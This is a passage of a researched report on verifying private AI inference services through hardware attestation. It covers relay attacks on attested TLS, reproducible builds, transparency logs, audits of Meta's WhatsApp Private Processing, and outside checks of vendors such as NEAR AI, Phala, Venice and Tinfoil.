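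The documentation is vaguer about how long a session lasts and how often the server replaces its keys ("periodically"). Cohere also presents frequent checks as evidence of the server's current state, which is only partly right. A fresh nonce proves that the evidence is new, but most of the measurements describe the software as it was when it loaded. If an attacker exploited a flaw in that software later, the next report could look the same.

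When a service runs on several servers, Cohere lets them share private keys so that any of them can decrypt a request, but a server gives its keys only to others that have passed attestation. The buyer may therefore verify one server while another answers the prompt, and must trust that the first server's software checked the second properly.

Outsiders also may not have been able to inspect all of the software. The documentation describes Cohere's code as open source, but Kerner reported that the company was still planning to release the full serving stack. Without the source code, a buyer can confirm which version is running but not what that version does with a prompt.

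### Connecting the report to the right machine

A genuine, fresh report with the right measurement doesn't prove that the machine at the other end of the connection produced it. In a relay attack, an impostor forwards the buyer's nonce to a genuine protected server and returns that server's report as its own.

Cohere defends against impostors by including the public key in the evidence and encrypting the prompt to that key. An impostor can still relay the evidence but cannot decrypt the prompt, as long as the private key has never left the protected machines.

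Other services combine attestation with TLS. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the client and server exchange values and compute a shared secret. They use this secret to derive keys for the rest of the handshake. The server then sends a certificate and a signature to prove its identity, and both sides derive new keys for the application's data, such as prompts. In "intra-handshake" attestation, the server sends its attestation evidence during the handshake.

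Some of these designs send the evidence instead of an ordinary certificate, so the client learns what software the server runs but may not learn whose server it is. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) showed that an attacker could divert a connection to a different server under two such designs, Intel's RA-TLS and an IETF proposal. The substitute server may be genuine hardware running approved software but belong to someone the buyer never chose to trust. That matters because, as Birkholz and colleagues note, physical possession of a device makes further attacks possible.

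### Seven designs that allowed relay attacks

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, then examined relay attacks. They used ProVerif, a program that analyses a mathematical model of a protocol and searches for attacks on it. The property they wanted to prove was roughly this:

If a client accepts evidence that a server produced, the client's connection uses the same key as the connection the server produced the evidence for.

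When this holds, evidence from one connection is useless on another. The researchers tested it for three keys: the initial shared secret (level 1), the key for the client's handshake messages (level 2), and the key that encrypts the client's data (level 3). A design that achieves a higher level also achieves the lower ones, but only level 3 covers the key that protects a prompt.

*Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, 2026) reports tests of seven choices of what to put in the attestation report to tie it to the connection, including a nonce, the server's public key, a value derived from the client's opening message, and various combinations. All seven allowed relay attacks. The three that used the value from the opening message achieved only level 1, and the other four did not achieve even that. The researchers' own proposal achieved level 2.

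Level 3 may be impossible with intra-handshake attestation alone because both sides derive the key for application data from the handshake messages, including the one that carries the evidence. To tie the evidence to that key, the server would have to include in the evidence a value that it can compute only after sending it. Attestation after the handshake avoids this problem because the key already exists.

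### How much the attack requires

If the report includes the server's public key, an attacker must already have the matching private key to carry out the relay attack. The vulnerability is listed in a public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2026-33697, and its official title includes the phrase "extracted ephemeral TLS keys". Designs that relied on a nonce alone were weaker because an attacker only had to forward the nonce.

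Sardar and colleagues describe several ways an attacker might obtain a server's private key. A flaw in the server's software might leak it, someone might supply the key from outside when the server starts, or the server might generate a predictable key from poor random numbers. Some AMD Zen 5 processors had a fault that could make them return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success, though this does not show that any particular attested service was affected. *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link* (Kolga and Albers, 2026), from Google Cloud and the security company Fr0ntierX, also identifies the private key as the weak point of attested connections.

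A key supplied from outside the protected server is the most worrying case for a buyer who distrusts the vendor, because the vendor could keep a copy and impersonate the server at any time. If the measured software generates the key and never exports it, an attacker must first find another flaw to steal it. A flaw serious enough to leak the key might expose prompts directly, so the relay attack may add less danger than its severity score implies. The relay attack would still let the attacker keep using a stolen key until the server replaced it.

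Cohere, which Sardar did not name, encrypts prompts separately with Oblivious HTTP, but its design also depends on keeping private keys secret. Anyone who obtained a leaked key could decrypt the prompts that buyers had encrypted to the matching public key.

### The products affected

*Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) covers products in use and names Contrast from Edgeless Systems, Cocos AI, Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp, and a prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. Trail of Bits, a security company, had reviewed Meta's system without using formal methods and had not found the relay attacks.

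Cocos AI publicly acknowledged the problem in February 2026, and the CVE entry followed in March with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The consortium's project archived its prototype in July. In September, Privasys, another affected developer, switched to attestation after the handshake. Meta updated its specification to include the server's public key as well as a nonce, but Sardar and colleagues still considered both Meta's system and Contrast vulnerable that month.

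They also compared the score with those of published attacks on confidential-computing hardware, most of which scored below 6 or received no CVE entry, and concluded that attested TLS was one of the weakest links in the field. The comparison is not a good guide for buyers, because attacks that need physical access or administrator rights get lower severity scores, and a vendor that runs its own servers has both.

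### The reply and the search for a standard

SC Magazine UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* suggested that the flaw might be in remote attestation itself, the protocol that confidential computing uses to establish trust. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, replied that the researchers had broken a particular way of connecting evidence to a TLS session. The hardware still isolated data and produced genuine reports.

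Van Lare is right about the scope of the result, since the researchers assumed that the hardware was sound. But Van Lare is vice-president of engineering at Anjuna, a confidential-computing company, and recommends the company's own method. That method checks each machine before any session starts and gives a secret only to machines that pass. The machines then use the secret to authenticate their connections, so an impostor without it cannot complete one. However, the method still needs a secure way to deliver the secret to the machine that produced the evidence, and it too would fail if the secret leaked.

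The IETF is trying to settle on a common method through its SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport) working group. The group's charter requires any solution to tie evidence to the TLS connection without modifying TLS itself. It also commits the group to working with researchers on formal analysis, which Sardar (2026) described as a first for an IETF working group.

*Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) proposes attestation during the handshake, with further attestation afterwards. Sardar found that an August version was still vulnerable to relay attacks, and argued that attestation after the handshake makes the earlier step unnecessary. Sardar has a stake in this dispute as a co-author of a rival proposal, which leaves the handshake unchanged and adds attestation afterwards. Usama and Tiru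 (2026) described the rival proposal as simple, clean and secure in their March slides presenting it.

Few members of the group seemed ready to choose at that stage. In a poll recorded in the March minutes of the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*, only 7 of 26 respondents had read the latest version of the handshake proposal. The proposal was still an individual submission in July. Without a standard, each vendor chooses its own way to tie evidence to a connection, so a buyer has to find out whether the private key is created inside the measured software and whether it can ever leave.

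## What the measurement covers and what it leaves out

On Intel and AMD hardware, a measurement is a 384-bit number. A vendor that wanted to keep every prompt could write a program to do so, publish that program's measurement as the reference value, and pass the check.

A matching measurement is evidence for the vendor's claim that it doesn't keep the buyer's data only if someone can trace the measurement to readable source code and a competent person has read that code. The buyer also has to know which other versions the vendor may run, and who can change the software or obtain its keys. If any of this is missing, the buyer still has to take the vendor's word.

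### From source code to a measurement

Tinfoil's *Publish, Audit, Attest* (2025) describes how a small vendor can supply much of this. Tinfoil publishes all the code for its protected environment.

Servers run compiled programs, though, and a vendor could publish one version of the source code and compile another. *Verifying TEE Applications*, a guide to the Dstack framework for running software in TEEs, points out that attestation identifies the compiled program but doesn't show that it came from the code people reviewed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the assurance fails whenever one of the parties controls the build, even if nobody has tampered with the build.

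A reproducible build solves this problem. Anyone can compile the published source code and get an identical program with an identical measurement, so it no longer matters who compiled the copy on the server. Reproducible builds are difficult to achieve because compilers and packaging tools often record details, such as the time, that differ between builds. Every step has to be repeatable, from compiling the program to assembling the virtual machine's disk image. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open design for private AI services, describes doing this for a whole confidential virtual machine at production scale as an unsolved problem.

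Many vendors therefore need a substitute. Tinfoil has GitHub, the code-hosting site, compile its software automatically and sign a record of the source version and tools used. As of September 2025, when Tinfoil last updated its explanation, it was still working on reproducible builds. Until it has them, its customers have to trust GitHub, which has no obvious reason to help Tinfoil cheat. Dstack compiles some of its own components inside a TEE, so that attestation covers the build as well as the result. This removes the need for an outside builder but makes the buyer rely on the same hardware for both.

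### Which versions may run

Vendors update their software often, and a buyer can't review every new measurement before sending the next prompt. A vendor can instead record each version in a transparency log, a public record that it can add to but not delete from. The buyer's software refuses to connect to a server whose measurement is not in the log.

A vendor could direct one customer to a special version that copies prompts, and without a log nobody else would ever see it. A log requires the vendor to publish that version's measurement first, where anyone could find it later. This raises q, the chance of being caught in the honesty condition, but only if the vendor also publishes the software behind each measurement and somebody outside the company looks at it.

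A log also keeps old versions, including some with publicly known flaws. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of attackers who run a retired version that can still obtain decryption keys. The buyer's software therefore has to reject entries older than a set age or check a list of withdrawn versions.

### Who controls updates and keys

The vendor normally decides what goes into the log. If the buyer's software accepts any version listed there, the vendor can replace a program that handles prompts carefully with one that doesn't, add the new version to the log, and keep receiving the buyer's prompts. A buyer can avoid this by accepting only particular measurements, but then the service stops at each update until someone has reviewed the new version. As a compromise, Dstack requires several people to sign any change to its key-management software.

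Long-lived keys create a similar problem. A key held only in a protected machine's memory disappears when the machine restarts, so saved conversations and uploaded documents need keys that last longer. These are usually stored in a separate key-management service, which releases them only to software with an approved measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note, in discussing model weights, that anyone who can edit the list of approved software can in effect decrypt the data. The same applies to a customer's documents. A vendor could run exactly the program it published and still read stored files through a second program that an administrator had approved. Buyers can avoid this by holding their own keys.

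### Seven properties of a private AI service

*OpenPcc* compares several designs on seven properties. Its grades for three of them, and for OpenPcc itself, were as follows.

| Property | Meaning | Apple | Google | Anthropic | OpenPcc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end encryption | Only the machine running the model can read the prompt | Full | Full | Partial | Full |
| Non-retention | The machine erases the prompt, and anything derived from it, before the response leaves | Full | Full | Partial | Full |
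| Reproducible builds | Outsiders can rebuild the software and obtain the same measurement | Partial | None | None | Full |
| User anonymity | Nothing in the request identifies the user | Full | Full | None | Full |
| Remote attestation | Users can check hardware evidence before sending a prompt | Full | Full | None | Full |
| Separation of trust | The company running the service does not also vouch for the hardware | None | Full | Full | Full |
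| Non-proprietary hardware | Anyone can buy the necessary hardware | None | Partial | Partial | Full |

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for Apple devices to process themselves. Google's Private AI Compute does much the same for Google's phones. Anthropic's entry is a design it published with Pattern Labs in June 2025, not a running service, so some of its grades are harsh. For example, it gets no credit for reproducible builds, which the design recommends, because Anthropic released no software to rebuild.

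The researchers compared their own system, OpenPcc, with its rivals on properties they had chosen, and only OpenPcc received full marks on every property. The marks are for the system they hope to build. The existing prototype runs Llama-3 8B, a small model, on an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100. It starts from a Debian Linux image that is not reproducible, and it has no transparency log. It also lacks the relay that would hide a user's internet address, and according to the paper, OpenPcc will provide anonymity only once the relay exists.

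The prototype also shows how little a measurement may cover. Among the client's checks, the paper names only one specific measurement of the virtual machine's software, the firmware measurement. If the client checks nothing else, someone could replace the operating system or the program that runs the model and still pass the checks. The client also accepts processors that Intel reports as out of date.

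Two of the grades contradict the paper's text. The table gives Google full marks for separation of trust, but the text criticises Google for lacking it. The table gives Anthropic no marks for remote attestation, but the text says that all three companies' designs provide it. The text seems more reliable in both cases, since Anthropic's design relies on attestation throughout.

### When the operator vouches for its own hardware

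The paper's main objection to Apple and Google is that the same company runs the service and certifies its hardware. Apple designs the chips in Private Cloud Compute, runs the servers and operates the authority that certifies them. Google likewise relies on its own AI chips and certificate authority. If either company certified a machine that lacked the promised protections, users could not tell from the evidence. A service on Intel and Nvidia hardware could not deceive its users this way without forging the chip makers' signatures or getting their help.

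Small vendors don't make chips, so they meet this requirement almost automatically. Their customers rely on the reputation of Intel, AMD or Nvidia, which would lose far more than one start-up's business if they signed false evidence. Apple's users rely on Apple's reputation, which is also valuable. The objection would be much more serious against an unknown company that certified its own machines.

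Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2026, announced that some of Private Cloud Compute would run in Google's data centres on Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs, alongside Google's own security chip. Where a compromised component could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google Cloud hardware it uses for the service, to guard against supply-chain tampering.

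The new arrangement lets outsiders inspect more. Apple treats the host's firmware and operating system as part of the software it must disclose and lock down, rather than relying on the TEE alone to keep out the host. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple built an open-source version of this host software for the purpose. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust. It described the summer of 2026 as a preview period in which it would phase in the protections, and promised an updated security guide later in the year. InfoQ (2026) reported that Apple was still running its original servers, so the objection still applies to requests those servers handle.

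Outsiders could already examine much of Apple's software. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools and documentation that Apple released in 2024. According to SecurityWeek, researchers could run published versions in a virtual environment and check that the log was consistent. Apple also released the source code of some components, including one that validates attestations and one that filters logs to keep private data from leaking. This gives outsiders more to study than most small vendors' customers could expect, though it falls short of a reproducible build.

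Google has disclosed less about its own service. The security company NCC Group (2025) reviewed parts of Private AI Compute, including its transparency log. Google's *Private AI Compute Technical Brief* links to instructions for a published ledger. TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device-level privacy* reported that Google planned more transparency and attestation in later releases. The open-source host software from June 2026 supports Apple's service, so it doesn't by itself make Google's easier to check.

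### The audit of WhatsApp's private AI

Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users ask an AI model to summarise messages that Meta is not supposed to read. It uses AMD processors and Nvidia H100s. The app connects only to software whose measurement appears in a log that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, maintains.

Before launching WhatsApp Private Processing, Meta hired Trail of Bits to look for weaknesses. Six consultants spent a combined 12 weeks on the system in February 2025, with access to the source code and to machines running it. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports 28 issues: eight of high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. The consultants found no sign that Meta could read users' data during processing or kept it afterwards, but several flaws would have let an insider at Meta get around the protections.

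These were the eight high-severity issues:

| Problem | Possible consequence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The software loaded some settings after the measurement | An insider could change the program's behaviour without changing its measurement | Fixed |
| The measurement omitted tables describing the machine's hardware | A malicious host could supply false tables and gain access to protected memory | Fixed |
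| The app trusted the patch level that the firmware reported | Compromised old firmware could pass as up to date | Fixed |
| Attestation reports contained nothing to show that they were new | Someone who broke into one machine could reuse its report indefinitely | Fixed |
| The app did not check which log an entry came from | An insider could list a malicious version in an unmonitored test log | Fixed |
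| The software did not check the GPU's attestation | The model could run on a GPU without the expected protections | Fixed |
| Nothing tied the evidence to processors that Meta owned | An attacker could use a processor whose keys they had extracted elsewhere | Partly fixed |
| Outsiders could not reproduce the software images | Reviewers could not confirm that the images matched the source code | Partly fixed |

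In the first two cases, the attestation report would have been genuine and the measurement would have matched, because the hash covered only what Meta's engineers had included in it and the software trusted other inputs that the host controlled. Meta fixed the settings problem by restricting what the software would accept, and the hardware table problem by including the tables' expected contents in the measurement. To check patch levels, the app now uses a certificate signed by AMD. To show that a report is new, the server includes in it a random value from the app's opening message, but Sardar and colleagues later found that this did not prevent relay attacks.

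Meta fixed 16 issues completely and four partly before launch. It left the other eight unfixed, three of low severity and five informational, and gave a reason for each. One of these unfixed issues is that the log depends on a single party, Cloudflare, being honest. Meta replied that an attacker would need both companies' cooperation.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, published in April 2026, attributes the problems to implementation and deployment rather than to a fundamental flaw in TEEs. That fairly describes the six problems that Meta fixed by changing its own software. It fits the processor ownership problem less well, because AMD's design doesn't fully protect against advanced physical attacks and Meta had to compensate by keeping track of its chips. The distinction also doesn't help a buyer much, because the check would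 have succeeded either way. Trail of Bits expects other TEE services to repeat the same mistakes.

### What a second audit found

Meta also hired NCC Group, which spent 115 person-days on the message-summary service in the first half of 2025. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 findings, of which Meta fixed 16.

The two teams' findings overlapped only partly, so a single audit evidently does not find everything. NCC Group found that a malicious host could have attached extra network connections that might leak private data, a problem Trail of Bits did not list. Both found that log entries never expired, so an attacker could have kept using an old version with known flaws. NCC Group counted this among its most notable findings, while Trail of Bits rated it informational, which shows that competent auditors can disagree about what matters.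 Meta's app now rejects entries for the virtual machine's software after three weeks.

Bakos Lang and colleagues also note that, after the fixes, WhatsApp users still had to trust Meta not to hide malicious behaviour in the parts that are not open source, and to guard the keys that sign its software. Users must also trust Meta not to collude with Cloudflare or with Fastly, the company that hides users' internet addresses from Meta.

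Meta has since published more about the system, including a white paper. According to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*, the white paper describes programs as open to audit, but models and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) as private. Outside reviewers can examine the private files only under confidentiality agreements.

In May 2026 Meta extended Private Processing to Incognito Chat, a private mode for its AI assistant. That month the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the public log. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reported that 30 were still in their initial state and the other 10 had never been initialised. The white paper describes weekly updates to the base software, so at least some sections should have changed. This suggests that outsiders may have been unable to use the log for its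 main purpose, finding out which versions Meta was running. As TechRepublic cautioned, it does not show that Meta could read anyone's chats.

### Vendors that cannot afford an audit

The two audits took about 180 working days, including the time Trail of Bits spent checking fixes. At an assumed $2,000 a day, they would cost $360,000, nearly twice the yearly profit of the small vendor in the earlier example. The auditors found eight serious problems even though Meta had already reviewed the code internally. A buyer should therefore assume that an unaudited service probably has some gaps of this kind, even if its attestation works perfectly and its founders are honest.

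A small vendor can reduce the risk by keeping its code short, which leaves fewer places for mistakes. Tinfoil says the code for its protected environment fits into a handful of files, short enough for an ordinary language model to read at once, which makes a cheap review more practical. But that code runs on top of an operating system and other open-source software, and many of Meta's problems arose in the interaction between the protected machine and its host. Reading the vendor's own files might not have revealed them.

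Vendors can also share components, so one audit serves many of them. Dstack's developers say its operating system is open source, reproducible and audited. TikTok released its own design for private AI as open source in December 2025 (Sun and Guzzo, 2026, *Private AI*). A vendor that adopts such a system still has to configure it correctly, and the original audit would not cover the vendor's settings or additions.

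Testing how the system responds to bad inputs is much cheaper than an audit, and Trail of Bits believes such testing would have caught many of the issues it found at Meta. A small vendor could check that its client rejects an old report, an outdated patch level or an entry from the wrong log, and publish the tests for buyers to run themselves. Passing them would not show that the software is sound, but a vendor that had never tried them would have little basis for saying its checks work.

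If a vendor pays for an audit, it should ask the auditor to state the measurement of the version reviewed. The buyer's software could then detect when the vendor switches to a different version, which it cannot do with a SOC 2 report. This is less useful for a system like Meta's, where the audited version may be out of date within a week. A small vendor could keep an audited version running for longer, but only by delaying other changes, including security fixes.

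## What outside checks of small AI vendors have found

Small companies were among the first to sell attested AI. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey from June, lists NEAR AI, RedPill, Venice, Tinfoil and Chutes as offering it in production, while Microsoft's Azure had a preview and Anthropic had a design paper. Outsiders can test these services because customers receive attestation evidence. Only a few people have done so publicly, but their findings are the most direct evidence of how well attestation works for vendors without a reputation.

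### A daily test of the evidence

Andrew Miller runs *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that tests several vendors every day. A program requests attestation evidence for each model on its list, checks the evidence and publishes the results. The data and code are public too, so anyone can repeat the test. The results table covers seven checks:

- The evidence contains the nonce that the program sent.
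- The processor's report is genuine.
- The report covers the service's public key.
- The GPU has supplied valid evidence of its own.
- The key matches the address that the service publishes for it.
- The evidence includes a hash of the configuration file that lists the programs to run.
- If prompts pass through a gateway, the machine behind it has also supplied valid evidence.

Some checks apply only to some services because the vendors' designs differ. A final column shows whether a model passed all the checks its design requires.

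Miller also gives each vendor a verdict based on a longer checklist, which a program cannot work through by itself. It covers back doors, whether outsiders can reproduce the measured software, and whether the operator can change that software without anyone noticing. Stage 1 means that the service meets the checklist. Stage 0 means that it fails an important item or reveals too little for anyone to tell. These were the verdicts in May 2026:

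| Service | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| NEAR AI | Stage 1 | A public blockchain records every configuration change, and a strict client rejects new configurations until someone has reviewed them |
| RedPill, models hosted by Phala | Stage 0 | The operator can give itself administrator access to the protected machine |
| RedPill, models hosted by Chutes | Stage 0 | The evidence includes neither a GPU check nor a configuration hash |
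| Tinfoil | Stage 1 | The settings that Tinfoil can change do not affect the path of a prompt |
| Venice | Stage 0 to 1 | Security depends on which company hosts the model, and the evidence was sometimes unavailable |

Venice's instructions for AI agents received a separate Stage 0 because they left out the standard verification steps.

The verdicts assume that the buyer's client is as strict as a version of Hermes, an open-source AI agent, that accepts only specific, reviewed configurations. This assumption matters most for NEAR AI. In March and April 2026, the company removed a setting that had let its operator redirect prompts to other machines, and its gateway began checking each machine's evidence before using it. But the gateway still had no list of approved configurations, so it would have accepted any up-to-date Intel machine with the right type of protection, whatever software it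 ran. Hermes closed this gap on the buyer's side, but a customer with an ordinary client did not get a Stage 1 service.

Miller is a computer scientist who has taught at the University of Illinois and worked with Flashbots, a blockchain research company. Dstack's developers credit Miller as an inspiration for the framework, which Phala develops and uses. The registry also relies on Phala's verification software, which has a flaw in how it checks signatures. Phala's own models still received one of the registry's worst verdicts, even though these ties could have biased the registry in Phala's favor.

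### Passing the checks with a back door

The automated results and the verdicts did not agree in May. Only one of the table's 22 entries passed overall, a GLM-5 model that Venice sold and NEAR AI hosted. That entry still failed the check on the machine behind the gateway, so either the design did not require that check or the overall result was wrong. Tinfoil had a Stage 1 verdict but did not pass a single automated check. Two of its six entries ended in connection errors and the other four were blank. Given the favourable manual review, the program may have been unable to read Tinfoil's evidence.

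The entry for gpt-oss-20b, one of RedPill's Phala models, passed five checks. Its evidence was fresh, came from a genuine Intel processor, and covered the encryption key, the GPU and the configuration. But Phala was running a development version of dstack's operating system, which includes remote login and debugging tools. A startup script could install a login key supplied by the operator, and anyone with that key could log in to the protected machine as an administrator and read prompts.

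The measurement covered the script, so the attestation described the machine accurately. The automated checks confirmed that the description was genuine, but a person had to read it to find the back door. Miller noted that no check by the buyer could remove the problem. Phala could have removed it by switching to dstack's production version, which has no remote login, without changing anything else in the configuration.

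Phala had already paid for an audit of dstack. Two consultants from zkSecurity examined parts of it between 26 May and 13 June 2025, including the differences between the development and production versions and the hardening of the production version. Phala promptly addressed the findings in version 0.5.3. The RedPill models ran versions 0.5.5 and 0.5.8, which presumably contained the fixes, but Phala had deployed the development version. An audit of a shared component gives a buyer little assurance if the vendor deploys a version meant for testing.

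The audit also left at least one serious flaw in place. In October 2025, Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* disclosed a flaw in eight confidential-computing systems, including dstack. Someone who could alter a protected machine's disk could trick the machine into storing data unencrypted. zkSecurity's review four months earlier had included dstack's disk-encryption tool. Dstack's developers fixed the flaw within 12 days of hearing about it, and Trail of Bits knew of no attacks that had used it. Trail of Bits advised buyers to reject attestation reports from versions older than the fix, which is possible only if the buyer's software can identify those versions.

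### A request for DeepSeek, an answer from Qwen

On 5 May 2026, Hermes detected that NEAR AI's service was answering a request for DeepSeek-V3.1 with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The user received no warning. Hermes detected the substitution because it compares the model name the service reports with the one it requested, and the two did not match.

DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them for each token. The Qwen model has 122 billion and uses about 10 billion, so it should be much cheaper to run. A buyer who chose DeepSeek after testing it on contracts or medical notes would have been relying on the Qwen model, which they had never evaluated.

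The registry does not establish why this happened. NEAR AI may have redirected the retired model's name to a newer model so that customers' software would keep working, without meaning to deceive anyone. But when the registry's program requested another old model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, the service returned an error saying that the name was not valid. An error is inconvenient, but the buyer learns that they need to choose another model.

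A client that checked only for genuine hardware and approved software could have accepted the Qwen server, because the server may have had both. The substitution would not necessarily have exposed the prompt either. It broke claim 3, that the model the buyer pays for is the model that answers, but left claims 1 and 2 intact. Hermes's check compares model names, so it caught a service that reported the model it was actually running but would have missed one that falsely reported the requested model.

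### Bednar's audit of Venice

Venice sells access to many models and relies on other companies to host its encrypted ones. NEAR AI (2026) announced in March that Venice's users could choose models where "nobody, including the infrastructure provider, can see the data at all". Five months later, the developer Juraj Bednar examined another Venice route, which runs through machines operated by Phala.

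*Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026) describes the path of a prompt. Bednar's own open-source proxy checks the evidence from a gateway that Phala operates inside a TEE, and encrypts the prompt to the gateway's key. Venice passes the prompt along but cannot read it. The gateway decrypts it and sends it to a router, which forwards it to a machine with a GPU.

The buyer directly verifies only the gateway. The gateway's code checks the router's evidence and ties the connection to the key in that evidence, so it cannot check one machine and then send the prompt to another. A buyer who has verified the gateway's code therefore knows that this check runs. The gateway also signs a receipt that identifies the evidence it received. Bednar downloaded the router's evidence, verified it against Intel's certificates and confirmed the chain as far as the router.

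The GPU machine was the weak point. Its measurements did not cover the serving software or the model's weights, so the evidence could not rule out a program that logged prompts. In a summary posted on the social network Nostr as Juraj (2026), Bednar ranked this as one of the two most important gaps for confidentiality. The other was that an administrator might have had access to the gateway. The gateway's startup script could install a login key, as on RedPill's models, and the attestation did not show whether anyone had used this option.

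Several smaller problems weakened the evidence further:

- The gateway ran an unpublished development version of dstack, so outsiders could not reproduce it.
- It compiled its own code at startup using stored files that the measurement did not cover. The attestation identified the source code but not the exact program that ran.
- Its settings allowed public logs and detailed error messages, which could have exposed fragments of failed requests.
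- It did not publish the nonce it sent to the router, so a buyer could not tell whether the router's evidence was new or a recording.
- If the router failed its check, the gateway recorded the failure and sent the prompt anyway.

Phala had advertised protection against the last of these problems. In *Private AI Gateway* (2026), published in June, it promised "fail-closed forwarding", meaning the gateway would refuse to send a prompt if the next machine could not supply the required proof. Bednar found that the gateway's software supported this but that the feature was off on the route Venice used. Customers could not turn it on, because Venice's service rejected the request. The receipts Phala advertised did work, and a customer could have used them to discover a failed check afterwards.

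Bednar concluded that Venice could not read prompts on this route, but that Phala could if someone had installed a login key or if the software on the GPU machine kept logs. The audit found no evidence that either had happened. Bednar still considered the attestation "substantially more evidence than an ordinary provider's promise not to log". That seems right about Venice. For Phala, the evidence mostly showed how it could gain access, so a buyer still had to trust it not to.

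The encrypted service also could not carry the structured instructions that AI agents use to call other software, and coding agents that used it failed after a few exchanges. A buyer who needs agents might therefore give up the encryption.

Bednar is not a professional auditor, and had an interest in the subject as the author of a proxy for Venice. Bednar spent a few days on the work, using Qwen 3.8-Max, with Claude Opus 5 to verify the results. The check was far shallower than the WhatsApp audits, whose teams had months to work and access to Meta's source code. But it cost Venice and Phala nothing and didn't require their cooperation. As AI makes such checks cheaper, small vendors could expect more of them.

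### An intruder in a Stage 1 service

Despite its good verdict in May, NEAR AI was breached through an ordinary software flaw. According to its *Security Incident Report* (2026), published on 9 November, an intruder exploited a vulnerability in SGLang, the open-source program that ran its models. This gave the intruder control of software on one server and a way into the rest of the company's infrastructure.

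The intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users of a discontinued chat service. They also accessed 18 AI agents on an older system outside any TEE and retrieved chat histories, settings and logs. Logs exposed two other customers' access keys. On 8 November, the intruder could have watched the server process customers' requests, including those in confidential mode.

The program that runs the model has to read each prompt, so someone who takes control of it can read prompts too, even inside a TEE. Because the measurement describes the software as it was when it loaded, a buyer who checked NEAR AI's evidence during the intrusion might have found nothing wrong.

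The registry's verdict was not wrong, because its checklist mainly covers what the operator could do in secret. A vulnerability in approved software written in good faith falls under claim 4, that the vendor's software is sound and the vendor fixes its flaws. Attestation helps with that claim only by identifying the software version, so that buyers can reject one with a known vulnerability. Buyers could not have used it to learn of this vulnerability before someone reported it.

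NEAR AI fixed the vulnerability, replaced the affected credentials and published its account the day after the intruder could have seen live requests. It said it had found no sign that anyone had opened the chat service's stored conversations or uploaded files. The prompt disclosure should count in its favour, but customers have only the company's word for what the intruder did. The company's March statement that nobody could see the data was too strong.

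NEAR AI has also added a second verifier, Intel Trust Authority, so customers no longer depend on NEAR AI alone to check its machines. This helps against a dishonest vendor, but it would not have stopped the intruder, because Intel's service checks the same kind of evidence about the same software.

### Fake secrets as a test

In another test that autumn, the security researcher HD Moore looked for actual misuse instead of examining attestation evidence. He put fake secrets, or "canaries", into prompts sent to AI companies and watched for anyone trying to use them. If someone uses a canary, it has leaked, even if every document and certificate looks correct.

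*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many AI hosts, disconnected three hosts during this campaign, apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. Losing OpenRouter would have been embarrassing for Phala, whose Dutch product page, *Private inferentie*, named it as one of Phala's three live partners.

Miller points out that Phala sells only TEE-based services, and that TEE-based hosts handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through OpenRouter each day. Phala was one of three disconnected companies, so TEE-based hosts make up a larger share of the disconnections than of the traffic. But three cases are weak evidence that these hosts are less secure, and comparing them with other small hosts would be fairer. The disconnection also doesn't prove that Phala's staff read anyone's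 prompts. A canary shows that somebody obtained a secret, but the leak could have happened at any point that handled the readable text.

Canaries help buyers by raising q, the chance of catching a vendor that cheats, without the vendor's cooperation. But they work only when the thief uses the stolen secret. A vendor that quietly kept prompts to train a model would probably never trigger one. Attestation can help investigators after a canary reveals a leak. Miller describes public logs that keep old attestation reports and code changes, so an auditor can later check what was running on the day the secret leaked.

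### Tinfoil, Chutes and the less examined vendors

When Tinfoil first explained its service in 2025, it was still working on reproducible builds. Its *Security and Privacy FAQ* now says that outsiders can reproduce the measurements of its router, which directs requests to the right model. The router's attested configuration fixes which model each name refers to, which should prevent a substitution like the one at NEAR AI. Tinfoil's client software does not send data if a check fails. Customers who connect without that software skip the checks at the moment of connection.

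In October 2026, Tinfoil replaced about a million lines of general-purpose firmware with 300 lines of its own. Reviewers now have much less code to read, but custom firmware has had less use elsewhere that might reveal its faults. Although Tinfoil sells verification, it has also completed a conventional SOC 2 Type II audit.

Engineers from Trail of Bits went through Tinfoil's public code in a webinar, guided by Tinfoil's Jules Drean. They presented it as what they do in the first few hours of a real audit. Tinfoil's willingness to allow this in public suggests some confidence, but a webinar of about an hour does not replace a full audit. Miller's Stage 1 verdict remains the more useful outside evidence.

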